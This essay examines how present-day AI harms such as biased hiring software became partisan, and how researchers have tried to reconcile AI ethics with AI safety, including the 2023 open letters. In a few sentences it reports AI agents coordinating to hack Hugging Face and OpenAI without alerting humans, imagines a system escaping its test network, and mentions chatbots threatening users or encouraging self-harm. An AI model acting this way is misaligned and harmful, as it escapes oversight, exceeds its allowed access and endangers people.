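# The politics of present-day AI harms and the attempt to connect them to long-term AI safety

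## Why present-day AI harms are political

Artificial intelligence (AI) raises two broad kinds of public concern. Present-day harms are damage that AI systems already do to identifiable people. Examples are a hiring program that rejects applicants of one race more often than others, a camera network that lets police track people by their faces, software that takes over clerical jobs, and a chatbot that encourages a child to self-harm. Long-term risks are possible catastrophic or irreversible outcomes of more capable AI, including loss of human control over it and human extinction. The names are conventional and do not reliably indicate timing. Many people who fear the catastrophic outcomes now expect them within years, and *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) points out that bias and inequality will be around for the foreseeable future.

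A community of researchers and advocates has formed around each concern. AI ethics centres on present-day harms, justice and accountability. One of its best-known members is Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who co-led Google's Ethical AI team until she left in 2020 in a dispute over a paper about the faults of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. AI safety centres on long-term and catastrophic risks. It grew out of the writings of the philosopher Nick Bostrom and of Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Its public figures now include Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, the method on which current AI is built. Some of its funding comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with available resources and that came to see advanced AI as one of the main threats to future generations. Texas Public Radio's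 *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a September 2026 guide, names Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) as a funder of the movement's causes.

Roytburg and Miller (2025) write in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* that AI safety researchers often blame failures on a badly specified objective, whereas AI ethics researchers blame social and technical systems that carry old inequities forward on a larger scale. Their study of 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 found that 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one camp. The divide is less strict than that figure suggests. The study sorted papers by keywords, and by that method 51 percent of researchers with two or more papers had used the vocabulary of both camps. A factual disagreement underlies the divide. According to Bristow and colleagues, people in AI safety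 generally think that uncontrollable systems will become possible if the technology keeps developing, while people in AI ethics generally think the chance is negligible for the foreseeable future. This disagreement leads to the distraction argument, the claim that talk of long-term risks takes attention and resources away from present-day harms.

Politicization is the process by which a question becomes contested between political camps, and polarization is a widening gap between their views on it. In the US, the partisan gap has closed on general worry about AI but widened on AI companies. Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025) reports a Pew survey in which 51 percent of Democrats and 50 percent of Republicans felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. In 2021 and 2023, Republicans had been about 15 points more likely to say so. The Washington Times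 (2026) reports that the Axios Harris poll of corporate reputations found the parties' views of AI companies roughly equal in 2024 and far apart two years later, with Democrats holding almost no favourable opinion of them.

The parties also differ in how much they trust the government to regulate AI. Pew Research Center (2025) found Republicans more likely than Democrats to trust the United States to do so, and Pew's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) describes the Democrats' greater doubt as a change from earlier surveys. A new president took office between the earlier and later surveys, and respondents may be judging him as much as the technology.

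Carry-over occurs when people's political view of one AI concern changes how they receive another. For example, a senator who regards rules against algorithmic bias as racial politics might, for that reason, distrust a bill on loss of control. If he instead opposed both measures because he dislikes regulation of any kind, his votes would be the same, but there would be no carry-over.

### A biased hiring system

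Suppose an employer buys software to sort job applications, and the software rejects Black applicants more often than white applicants with similar records. People can immediately blame the employer that used the software and the vendor that sold it. Black applicants lose interviews, which go to members of other groups. PsyPost's *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, which describes a study of public beliefs, cites the unequal spread of harms and benefits as one reason technological progress so easily becomes polarized.

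Remedies for AI harms take money or power from someone. An audit of hiring software costs the employer money and opens its records to outsiders. A legal duty to prevent discrimination exposes the employer and the software vendor to penalties. Any change to how the software selects applicants also changes who gets through.

How quickly AI harms become a partisan issue depends on the details of the proposal. For *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed 129 US state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and followed the debates behind AI laws in three states. The parties agreed in general terms, with 76 percent of the Democrats and 70 percent of the Republicans calling AI's social and ethical risks a major concern. In 2019 Illinois passed a law with support from both parties that required employers to tell applicants, and get their consent, before AI reviewed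 their interview videos. Two years later, legislators considered an amendment that would require employers to report the race and ethnicity of applicants and hires to a state department if they let AI alone decide whom to interview in person. A small group of Republicans in each chamber voted against the amendment, even though it had no enforcement provisions and a Republican representative spoke for it as a modest first step.

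A 2019 Idaho bill on software that estimates whether a defendant is safe to release before trial originally required proof that such tools were free of bias. Opponents denied that the bias existed or called it speculative. The Republican sponsor dropped the requirement but kept the part that opened the tools to public inspection, and the bill passed unanimously. He had help from the American Bail Coalition, a trade group whose members lose business when courts release people without bail. In Colorado, by contrast, a 2021 bill on discrimination in insurance pricing set twelve civil-rights, consumer and economic-justice organizations against the insurance industry, and it passed on a party-line vote.

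Jacobson and colleagues draw from these debates four "partisan triggers": how lawmakers define the problem, which policy tool they choose, who testifies, and which existing field of policy the bill falls under. Their evidence is limited, since about 2 percent of the legislators they wrote to replied and every bill they studied became law. In their survey, the partisan gap varied between present-day harms. Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to see more risk than benefit in police use of AI (51 against 18 percent), and somewhat more likely in the automation of labour (30 against 18). The parties nearly agreed on personalized recommendations, such as those of social media (53 and 48 percent). *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), based on surveys from 2022 and 2023, found significantly less support among Republican officials for bias audits in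 hiring, retraining for workers who lose their jobs to AI, and taxes on companies' use of robots.

The parties had taken sides on race long before software was involved. Under the US civil-rights doctrine of disparate impact, an employer can be liable for a practice that screens out one group more than another, even if nobody intended it to. Algorithmic bias often takes this form, because a program that never sees an applicant's race can still sort by something correlated with it, such as a postcode. In April 2025 President Donald Trump signed an order, published in the Federal Register as *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025), that makes it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The order criticizes the doctrine's effect on hiring at length and does not mention AI. Anyone who then proposed to audit hiring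 software for racial disparities was entering this dispute, whatever they thought of the technology.

In 2024 Colorado passed a law that gave developers and users of AI a duty of care to avoid "algorithmic discrimination" in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and health care. Trump's executive order of December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), singles out the law as an example of states forcing "ideological bias" into AI models. In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the law. The Justice Department moved to join the suit, arguing that a duty to prevent unintended disparate impact violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. According to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026), the department had never before intervened in a case against a state's AI rules.

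Colorado replaced its law within weeks. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed the new statute on May 14, and it will take effect in January 2027 unless xAI's case delays it, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) explains. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that the statute drops the concept of algorithmic discrimination. It mainly requires disclosure, with some rights to correct personal data and to ask for human review. EPIC, a privacy group that wanted stronger rules, records in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that Polis had reservations when he signed the original law and that attempts to amend it failed in 2025. Federal pressure was therefore one of several causes.

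Voters seem less divided than their representatives. *Support for Policies to Prevent AI Discrimination and Bias* (Voss, 2026) reports that 81 percent of Democrats and 72 percent of Republicans would require companies to prove that AI used for decisions about jobs, loans and housing does not discriminate. The poll probably overstates support, because a civil-rights coalition commissioned it, the respondents came from an opt-in online panel, and the question mentioned no cost or counter-argument. Even so, a nine-point gap with large majorities in both parties suggests that the harm itself does not put off Republican voters. On this evidence, the contest over biased hiring systems is mainly between officials, companies and organized groups, who have politicized the question without much polarizing the public.

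### An AI system that escapes

Now suppose that a system at an AI company escapes the closed network where its developers were testing it and keeps acting without their knowledge. If the worst fears are right, the damage threatens everybody. No group gains what another loses, and neither party has a long-held position on runaway software. In September 2024, Bristow and colleagues observed that some people on the left and some on the right took uncontrollable AI seriously, while others on each side did not, and that partisan politics had not yet entirely taken over the divide. Some critics in AI ethics see even this shared threat as political. They argue that elites worry about extinction because it is the one AI harm that would reach them too.

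Something close to the imagined case happened in the summer of 2026. Texas Public Radio reported that swarms of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) worked together to hack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI, and OpenAI itself, without alerting any human. As in the hiring case, the accused was a named company, but that alone did not clearly divide people along party lines. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders, a socialist, and Steve Bannon, a former Trump strategist, appeared at the same conference in Washington to demand strong restrictions on AI.

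Sanders and Bannon disagreed about what the restrictions should be. Sanders wanted an immediate pause in development, a permanent ban on AI more intelligent than humans in every domain, and a treaty with China. Bannon wanted slower development, a national regulator, and China cut off from American AI technology. The "tech right", a group of investors and officials who want AI to develop without regulation, rejected restrictions because they could let China overtake the United States. Each proposed restriction would burden someone. A pause would cost developers and their investors money, a treaty would require concessions to a rival government, and cutting China off would cost the firms that sell there revenue.

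The parties and their factions already had positions on these matters. In the survey by Jacobson and colleagues, 67 percent of Democratic legislators preferred formal government regulation of AI, compared with 38 percent of Republicans, most of whom favoured softer oversight or self-regulation by industry. Republicans also ranked private companies much higher among the voices worth listening to. The escaped system looks politically neutral as long as the discussion is limited to the danger, but with the hiring system, the old political dispute is part of the harm even before anyone proposes a remedy.

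### Four routes of carry-over

The politics of the hiring system could spread to the escaped system in several ways. The four below are a way to organize the cases from 2018 to 2026, not an established theory, and a single case may involve more than one.

- A shared word. "Safety" can mean protection from a biased police tool or protection from extinction, so that a politician who has come to dislike the word in one use may reject it in the other.
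- A shared text. President Joe Biden's order of October 2023, as AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) summarizes it, dealt with the security of AI systems, algorithmic discrimination and labour disruption together, and whoever revoked it over one of these revoked the rest.
- Shared people or funders. "Americanism, not effective altruism," ran a Defense Department post in September 2026, a slogan that can discredit whatever the movement pays for.
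- Shared remedies. The order of December 2025 in the Federal Register takes Colorado's discrimination law as its example and then sets a task force on state AI laws in general, if they conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy.

Bundling means putting both concerns into one text, law, institution or campaign, and its opposite is separation. Bundling makes carry-over possible, but also hard to measure. For example, *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* includes a survey question about regulation to ensure that AI systems are "safe, robust, and fair". Republicans supported it less than Democrats did, but nobody can tell from the answers whether "safe", "fair" or "regulation" lowered their support.

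The routes also call for different precautions. A new name may help if the trouble comes from a word, and separate bills may help if it comes from the text of a bill. Neither does much against an objection to regulating companies at all, which is also where carry-over is easiest to confuse with a plain dislike of regulation. The December order offers a small test of the difference. It directs officials to draft a federal law that would override conflicting state laws but leave alone otherwise lawful state rules on child safety. Hostility to state regulation was therefore not uniform, since the order exempted a present-day harm that is not widely seen as a cause of the left. It names no such exemption for catastrophic risk, though it leaves room for "other topics".

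Carry-over can also happen on the left. People who object to the present power of technology companies may take warnings of extinction to be those companies' own message. Bristow and colleagues list the reasons: such warnings advertise the product as powerful, invite rules that burden smaller competitors, and draw regulators away from copyright and surveillance. Personal and financial ties add to the suspicion. Texas Public Radio notes that Holden Karnofsky, who founded Coefficient Giving, works at the AI company Anthropic and is married to one of its co-founders. Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire convicted of fraud in 2023, was a prominent supporter of effective altruism. The Democrats' falling opinion of AI companies makes this reaction plausible, but the polls covered the companies' reputations, not extinction. Some in AI ethics have made working together conditional on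 people in AI safety admitting that their warnings benefit the companies, whether or not the warnings are true.

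## Researchers' proposals for joining AI ethics and AI safety

According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), AI ethics and AI safety began to take shape as formal research fields in the mid-2010s. Proposals to reconcile them followed within a few years. Several came from people at institutes that study catastrophic or long-term risks, including the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The proposals differ on what divides the fields, and therefore on what could join them.

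### Moving the dividing line

Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, divided AI experts into "presentists", who want attention to go to existing and near-term AI, and "futurists", who want it to go to radically transformative AI that may come later. Most presentist researchers prefer systems they can build and test, and some worry that talk of superhuman machines will make their field less respectable. Some futurists want to build a general intelligence for the sake of the achievement. Others argue on ethical grounds that if every life counts equally and future people could vastly outnumber the living, even a small chance of human extinction matters more than almost any present problem. Baum admits that this can seem harsh when the present problem is racial bias in criminal sentencing, but he points out that opposition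 to racial bias rests on the same principle of equality.

Baum proposed regrouping the experts by motive into "societalists", who would develop AI for its effects on society, and "intellectualists", who would develop it for its own sake. Presentists and futurists who care about society would then be allies with different priorities. They could persuade more AI researchers to take responsibility for consequences, and work on technical problems that matter for both weak and powerful systems, such as how to prevent unintended harm. They could also press for laws general enough to still apply as the technology changes. Baum expected near-term issues to win more support, and suggested emphasizing them in the hope that some recruits would later accept the case for future generations. A presentist could therefore reasonably suspect that the alliance was meant to recruit people to the futurist side.

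Baum ended by rewriting a 2016 passage in which Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, had called fears of superintelligent machines a distraction from discrimination by algorithms. In his version, the distraction is the celebration of AI as an intellectual triumph. He kept her point about inequality at work and in the courts, and added medical devices, self-driving cars, weapons and a possible threat to humanity's existence. He left out her sentence about sexism and racism. The new passage is easier for both factions to accept, partly because it omits the most politically divisive words.

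In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) called the divide a mistake and gave each camp a practical reason to follow the other's work without changing sides. They argued that people concerned with the long term should look at present policies, research directions and collaborations, because these could significantly affect later outcomes. They also argued that people concerned with the short term could use the other camp's forecasting and contingency planning. An agency that learns to inspect hiring software, for instance, might later have to inspect far more capable systems. The exchange is uneven, however, because a safety researcher can value that agency without changing any belief about AI, whereas plans for uncontrollable AI are of little use to someone who thinks the chance of it is negligible.

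Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, objected to the two labels themselves. People used "near-term" and "long-term" sometimes for when a problem arises, sometimes for how advanced the technology is, and sometimes for how much anyone knows about it. Prunkl and Whittlestone replaced the single distinction with four scales:

- Capabilities: how advanced the AI is. Research on how transformative AI would affect international security lies towards the advanced end.
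- Impacts: how far ahead the effects lie. Research on how today's data-hungry applications will change norms of privacy lies towards the distant end, although the applications already exist.
- Certainty: how well researchers understand the problem. Algorithmic bias lies towards the well-understood end.
- Extremity: how large the effects could be. The possibility that AI could end humanity lies at the far end.

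A single question can fall at quite different points on the four scales. One example is whether the algorithms that employers and police use now could make social inequality irreversible. The systems already exist, but their effects would unfold over a long time, the answer is uncertain and the harm could be very large. Prunkl and Whittlestone feared that researchers were neglecting such questions because the questions fitted neither camp.

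Separating the scales can also clarify what people disagree about. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered Bostrom's warnings with survey evidence that experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument never assumed it was near. Prunkl and Whittlestone think Etzioni and Bostrom disagreed about whether work on the problem was important and feasible yet, and they argue that researchers should state such assumptions openly. After the public quarrel of 2023, Häggström proposed in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024) that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" be dropped, because many leading experts had come to think that the decisive advances could arrive within the decade.

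Clearer terms would remove some misunderstandings but would not change the politics. A biased hiring program and a self-driving car crash rate similarly on all four scales, yet only the hiring program draws people into the dispute over race. Some of the assumptions researchers would have to state are also moral, such as whether the worst-off should be helped first, and stating them might clarify a disagreement without making it less heated.

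### Agreement on a measure without agreement on the reasons

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, worried more about how officials saw researchers than about how researchers understood one another. If the two camps competed in public for attention, policymakers might treat them as interest groups and discount both. A public debate between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley in 2003 had hurt nanotechnology by leaving people with a caricature of the field. By contrast, the experts who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s agreed on concrete goals and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting them. Stix and Maas thought the opportunity for AI might be brief, since a shift in political mood could make policymaking much harder.

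Stix and Maas took their solution, the "incompletely theorized agreement", from the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein. His *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) described how people in legal disputes settle on a result, and on a narrow explanation for it, while leaving fundamental principles open. People who disagree about an abstraction move to something more particular. Two judges might agree that a police search was unlawful, one because she values privacy and the other because he distrusts the police. Stix and Maas recommended the method where a disagreement looks unlikely to end soon and a practical problem is urgent.

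They suggested using it for norms on publishing risky research, for military AI, for AI-made disinformation, and for systems that covertly shape what people perceive and do. For covert influence, for example, a law could require companies to disclose when they use AI to steer people's behaviour and hold them responsible for the effects. A supporter from AI ethics might want this law because firms already profit from surveillance and hidden nudges. A supporter from AI safety might want it out of fear that a future government could use much stronger tools to permanently impose its values on society. Both could support the same clauses, and the law need not mention either reason.

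The law's supporters may disagree again when officials apply it. A regulator with few inspectors must decide whether to begin with advertising and workplace monitoring or with the most capable new models. It must also decide what counts as steering. Officials often settle such questions by looking to a law's purpose, but the supporters agreed to leave this law's purpose open. Stix and Maas acknowledge this weakness, calling such agreements a stopgap that can break down unexpectedly as AI changes. They add that an early bargain can cut short a discussion that would have produced a better policy.

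These researchers advise keeping to concrete measures, such as a certification scheme with named tests instead of a promise of responsible development. The ethics and safety camps then have to bargain during drafting over whether to include a test for bias, a test for dangerous capabilities or both. Afterwards officials have less to interpret until the tests go out of date, which in AI can happen quickly. Vague wording is useful elsewhere. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, considers agreement on abstractions such as equality under the law crucial to making constitutions. But a constitution usually comes with courts that decide what its abstractions mean, and a coalition of researchers has no such body to settle its disputes.

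Partisan politics poses a separate problem, because politicians outside the coalition have not agreed to anything. Sunstein's *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (2024), the text of lectures from 1994, does address bitter disagreements, in societies divided over wealth, race and gender. The Idaho law on pretrial risk software illustrates what can be lost in reaching agreement, since it passed unanimously but without the proof of fairness that the bill had first required. The remaining right of inspection could suit both the bail industry and people worried about bias, for different reasons. A measure can conceal a contested reason only if its contents do not reveal it. A duty to publish how software works or to report serious accidents can serve many purposes, but a duty to compare hiring rates by race has an obvious one.

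In *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, Sætra and Danaher (2023) distinguish the evaluation of particular risks from the politics of risk. Two people can agree on how likely a harm is and still disagree about who should pay to prevent it. An incompletely theorized agreement can leave other questions open, but it has to settle who pays, and people who object to the cost can resist it without holding any theory of AI.

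### Concentrated power as the common cause

The opposite strategy joins the two concerns by making both openly political. It rests on the argument that present-day harms and long-term risks have the same cause, which is that a few companies can make decisions that affect everyone without having to ask them. If AI is much weaker than its makers claim, the companies are still putting unreliable systems into people's lives, and the promise of superintelligence helps them excuse the damage. If superintelligence is close, the same companies are risking everyone's survival without consent. People who disagree about which of these is true can therefore oppose the same companies.

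A coalition built on this argument could use competition law, copyright suits, liability for harmful outputs and limits on computing power. It could also demand restrictions on research itself, since the money and influence companies gain from research make it harder to stop them from deploying the results. It would seek support in the press, protests and political parties as well as among experts. One precedent is solar geoengineering, the idea of cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, which fairly small coalitions helped hold back for years.

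The strategy has an advantage over Stix and Maas's proposal because its supporters agree on a reason as well as a measure. A regulator unsure how to apply a rule can therefore ask which reading would make a powerful company more accountable. The argument also starts from the criticism of corporate power in AI ethics, which may reassure people who suspect that warnings of extinction serve AI companies.

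Concentrated power does not explain every harm, though. A school may buy cheap biased software from a small vendor, and a criminal may misuse a model that anyone can download. The remedies can also conflict. Breaking up the largest companies would spread power, but someone who fears loss of control may prefer a few closely supervised developers to many competing ones. In a broad coalition, each side would bring knowledge that the other lacks, but members may also avoid saying things that their allies find strange or offensive, which would make their thinking worse.

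Once campaigners present loss of control over AI as a case of corporate power, people will judge it partly by what they think of corporations. This framing could attract Democrats, who have a low opinion of AI companies, and right-wing populists such as Bannon, but it could repel Republican legislators, who tend to be more willing to listen to companies.

### Measuring the divide

All of these proposals assume that the two communities are far apart, and Roytburg and Miller tried to measure how far. They searched 102,329 conference papers for 114 AI safety terms, such as "loss of control", and 102 AI ethics terms, such as "racial bias", then used a language model to remove papers mainly about something else. They scored each remaining paper by the proportion of its matching terms that came from the safety list. Papers with only safety terms counted as pure safety, those with only ethics terms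 as pure ethics, and those with both as mixed. Fewer than one in ten were mixed. They classified authors in the same way, by combining the scores of their papers.

Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 73.5 percent of collaborations involving a safety researcher were with another safety researcher. The figure for ethics researchers was 68.2 percent. These figures produce the overall same-group rate of 83.1 percent if the calculation used only two groups. Mixed authors, who made up half of the total, would then have been either excluded or assigned to the closer group. If they were excluded, the 83.1 percent leaves out the people most likely to work across the divide.

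Roytburg and Miller identify the researchers who connect the two communities by their position in the network, as the 1 percent with the most co-authors, without naming them. These roughly 46 people appear on 58.0 percent of the shortest chains of co-authorship between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher, and Roytburg and Miller conclude that contact between the fields depends on a few brokers. But when they shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random among the authors, the best-connected 1 percent still appeared on 52.9 percent of such chains. Most of the concentration therefore comes from a few people writing with many others. The distance between the fields is also modest, since chains of five steps or fewer connect 16.9 percent of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 23.6 percent of pairs within safety and 15.0 percent of pairs within ethics.

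Co-authorship data cannot show why researchers work apart. Two researchers may never write together because they belong to different departments, use different methods or have never met, and each may still read and respect the other's work. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that counting joint papers misses other kinds of exchange. They still suggest that the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual, which goes beyond their data because the network contains no information about motives or party politics.

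*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examines the content of papers in AI ethics and AI safety rather than their authorship. A language model rated more than 3,500 papers on how directly each dealt with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' ideas. By this measure, 95.4 percent did not engage with the other field in any depth. Of the remaining 163 papers, 72 placed the two sets of concerns side by side without examining the tensions between them, 59 tried to bridge them, and 32 confronted the other field.

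Only 1.48 percent of ethics papers were confrontational, but that was more than four times the share of safety papers (0.34 percent). This fits the impression of Häggström, who supports AI safety, that demands for the other side to step back come overwhelmingly from AI ethics. Papers could count as confrontational for reasoned criticism, such as the argument that fears of losing control of AI assume abilities that deployed systems often lack. The ratings also involve a good deal of judgement. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh rated a sample themselves, they at first agreed only modestly with the model, and they revised some of their scores after reading its explanations.

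Bridging and confrontational papers both cluster around value alignment, the attempt to make AI act on human values. Bridging papers apply techniques from AI safety to the question of whose values a system should follow. Confrontational papers express doubt that anyone can combine contested values into a single target. The fields thus meet most often on an obviously political question. None of the 59 bridging papers dealt with robustness against attacks, a technical subject with much less political content.

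Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend cooperation on shared research problems and leave open whether the communities or their worldviews could or should unite. Roytburg and Miller want more, including shared tests of AI models, such as one that would require a model to resist jailbreaks (attempts to talk it out of its safeguards) and to treat social groups fairly. That would be bundling on a small scale, since an official who rejected group fairness as ideology would have to reject the security test too or separate the two. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think researchers who stay out of the other field's disputes may protect their funding from political polarization, but could also make the polarization worse, because crude ideas about each field survive when nobody examines them.

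## The 2023 open letters and the charge of distraction

The proposals for reconciling AI ethics and AI safety circulated mainly among researchers, but in the spring of 2023 the disagreement between the fields reached the newspapers. OpenAI had released the chatbot ChatGPT at the end of 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, in March. By the end of May two public statements had warned of catastrophe, and critics had answered that such warnings drew attention away from harm AI was already doing. Participants in *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, an interview study from 2022, had already worried that stories about superintelligence might distract people from more pressing issues.

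### A letter that named both kinds of harm

The first statement, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. The institute is a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Early signatories included Elon Musk and the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, and the letter later had more than 31,000 signatures.

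The letter made its case in four questions. Two were on subjects that also concern AI ethics: whether to let machines fill information channels with "propaganda and untruth", and whether to automate away all the jobs, "including the fulfilling ones". The other two were whether to develop nonhuman minds that might replace people, and whether to risk losing control of civilization. The signatories also wanted new regulators, independent audits, liability for harm caused by AI, and watermarks to tell synthetic media from real. Most of these measures would help against fake videos or biased hiring programs even if superintelligence never came.

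The letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, the 2021 paper behind Timnit Gebru's departure from Google. Its title compares language models to parrots that string likely words together without understanding them. Gebru wrote it with Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. On 31 March they published a reply to the letter on the website of the research institute Gebru had since founded, DAIR (2023).

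Gebru and her co-authors agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, including watermarking, which they had proposed in 2021, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They also thought the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms. They argued that companies were exploiting workers and taking data to build their products, that synthetic media were reproducing oppression and damaging the supply of information, and that power was becoming concentrated in a few hands. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and model designs and to take responsibility for what their products generate.

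"None" was an overstatement. The letter mentioned machine-made propaganda, and Gebru and her co-authors quoted with approval its line against leaving decisions to "unelected tech leaders". Still, they and other critics had reasons to be dissatisfied with how it treated present-day harms.

One reason was that the harms in the letter had no identifiable victims. *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* matched the letter's dangers with what it called real harms. It contrasted the prospect of losing all jobs with the treatment of artists whose work companies had used without credit or payment, and of workers who earned less than two dollars an hour filtering toxic content for ChatGPT. It suggested taxing AI companies to pay for the arts. Harms like these give people someone to blame and someone to compensate, while the letter's questions were about what machines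 might do to everybody. Gebru and her co-authors objected to this way of writing because it hides the people responsible. They wrote that accountability lies "not with the artifacts but with their builders".

The pause, the letter's main remedy, would also have done nothing for people AI had already harmed. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that it would not affect systems already on the market. At about the same time, Italy's data-protection authority banned ChatGPT over privacy concerns. A critic in The Conversation cited the ban and noted that the letter left out privacy.

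Critics also distrusted the letter's backers. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* describes the Musk Foundation as a major donor to the institute. Mitchell told the agency that the letter's priorities served the institute's supporters, and that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have". The reply on DAIR's site linked the letter to longtermism, the view that people in the far future matter as much as people alive today, and called that view a dangerous ideology.

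This distrust seems to be a dislike of powerful technology companies and their owners that spread to warnings about extinction through shared people and funders. But Gebru and her co-authors also considered "powerful digital minds" imaginary, and anyone who thinks a danger is imaginary will call warnings about it a distraction, whoever pays for them. The reply gives both reasons together, so readers can't tell from it how much the distrust contributed.

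Both sides wanted watermarks, outside scrutiny and companies held responsible for damage, so they could have reached the kind of agreement on measures that Stix and Maas had recommended two years earlier. But that method requires people to leave out their deeper reasons, and the letter opened with its deeper reasons.

### A statement about extinction alone

The second statement, a single sentence, declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), published on 30 May, lists Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatories.

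The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* kept long-term risks separate, whereas the pause letter had combined them with present-day harms. According to the statement's preamble, the organizers did this because people were already discussing a broad spectrum of risks but found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe ones. The organizers hoped that a short text would make this easier. In the press release, they called it crucial to address the harm that people around the world already felt, but the sentence that people signed did not mention that harm.

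In June, *Nature* published an editorial that made a prominent version of the distraction charge. The editors concluded that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" (quoted in *Big bang, low bar*). According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), the editorial objected that talk of doomsday encourages nations to race for more powerful AI and lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion of regulation.

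Some executives also made the distraction argument. Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs at Meta, said that current problems deserved full attention and doubted speculative predictions about what AI would become. The Center for AI Safety had noted that no leaders from Meta signed its statement. A company can evidently benefit from dismissing the risk of extinction as well as from warning of it, since the warnings might lead to limits on the models it wants to build. The distraction argument is useful to Meta and the extinction warnings are useful to OpenAI, but that does not make either of them wrong.

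Critics accused both statements of being a distraction, although the pause letter named present-day harms and the May statement did not. Naming the harms therefore did not prevent the charge. The comparison supports little more than that, because the statements also had different signatories and many critics had already taken a position by May.

Brauner and Chan, two volunteers who had helped draft the statement and collect signatures, answered the charge later in 2023 in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*. They pointed out that most signatories were academics who did not work for AI companies, but their main reply was that present-day harms and extinction risk have common causes. One is that developers do not know how to make AI reliably do what they intend. Their example is a program meant to allocate health care by need, which discriminated against Black patients because it used past spending as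 a measure of need and less money had been spent on them. The other is competition with little accountability, which leads organizations to deploy systems before checking them properly. Brauner and Chan blamed this for Microsoft's hurried release of a chatbot that threatened its users, and for the Dutch tax authority's use of risk profiles that helped push tens of thousands of families into poverty through false accusations of fraud.

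Brauner and Chan proposed four remedies for both problems: public oversight of computing power and data, independent audits, human control of critical decisions, and more money for research on safety and social effects. They admitted that work on the two problems sometimes differs. The causes are also easy to separate. In their health-care example, an engineer can see a badly chosen objective, and a critic of institutional racism can see a society that spends less on Black patients. A better objective would have corrected the program without changing the spending. More importantly, Brauner and Chan showed that someone could work on both problems at once, but the critics had claimed that officials, funders and the press would not do so in practice.

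The Future of Life Institute changed its approach too. In October 2023 it published a joint letter with Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group, calling for three US policies to address current and future harms. Its *Pro-Human AI Declaration* of March 2026 warned that companies were replacing people and concentrating power in unaccountable institutions. These concerns were similar to those Gebru and her co-authors had said were missing in 2023.

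### How the quarrel became two camps

Bristow and colleagues think that the letters and the attention they received made the tension between the fields much more visible. People came to picture two opposed groups, with everyone in AI ethics dismissing recent progress as hype and everyone in AI safety believing the hype.

Each group had grievances beyond the arguments about risk. According to Bristow and colleagues, people in AI ethics saw AI safety as a narrow circle of highly educated, mostly white men from elite universities, with more money and better access to officials. Some people in AI ethics had suffered professionally for reporting harms at companies that later invested in safety work. Some critics traced the whole field of AI safety to eugenics, and coined the acronym TESCREAL for a family of movements that includes effective altruism and longtermism. People in AI safety objected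 that this lumped distinct ideas together, and that preventing a catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else its advocates believe. They also complained that critics ridiculed their views instead of addressing their arguments, for example by calling language models "spicy autocorrect". The dispute was heated enough that Bristow and colleagues withheld some references to protect individuals, and did not name the people who had commented on their draft.

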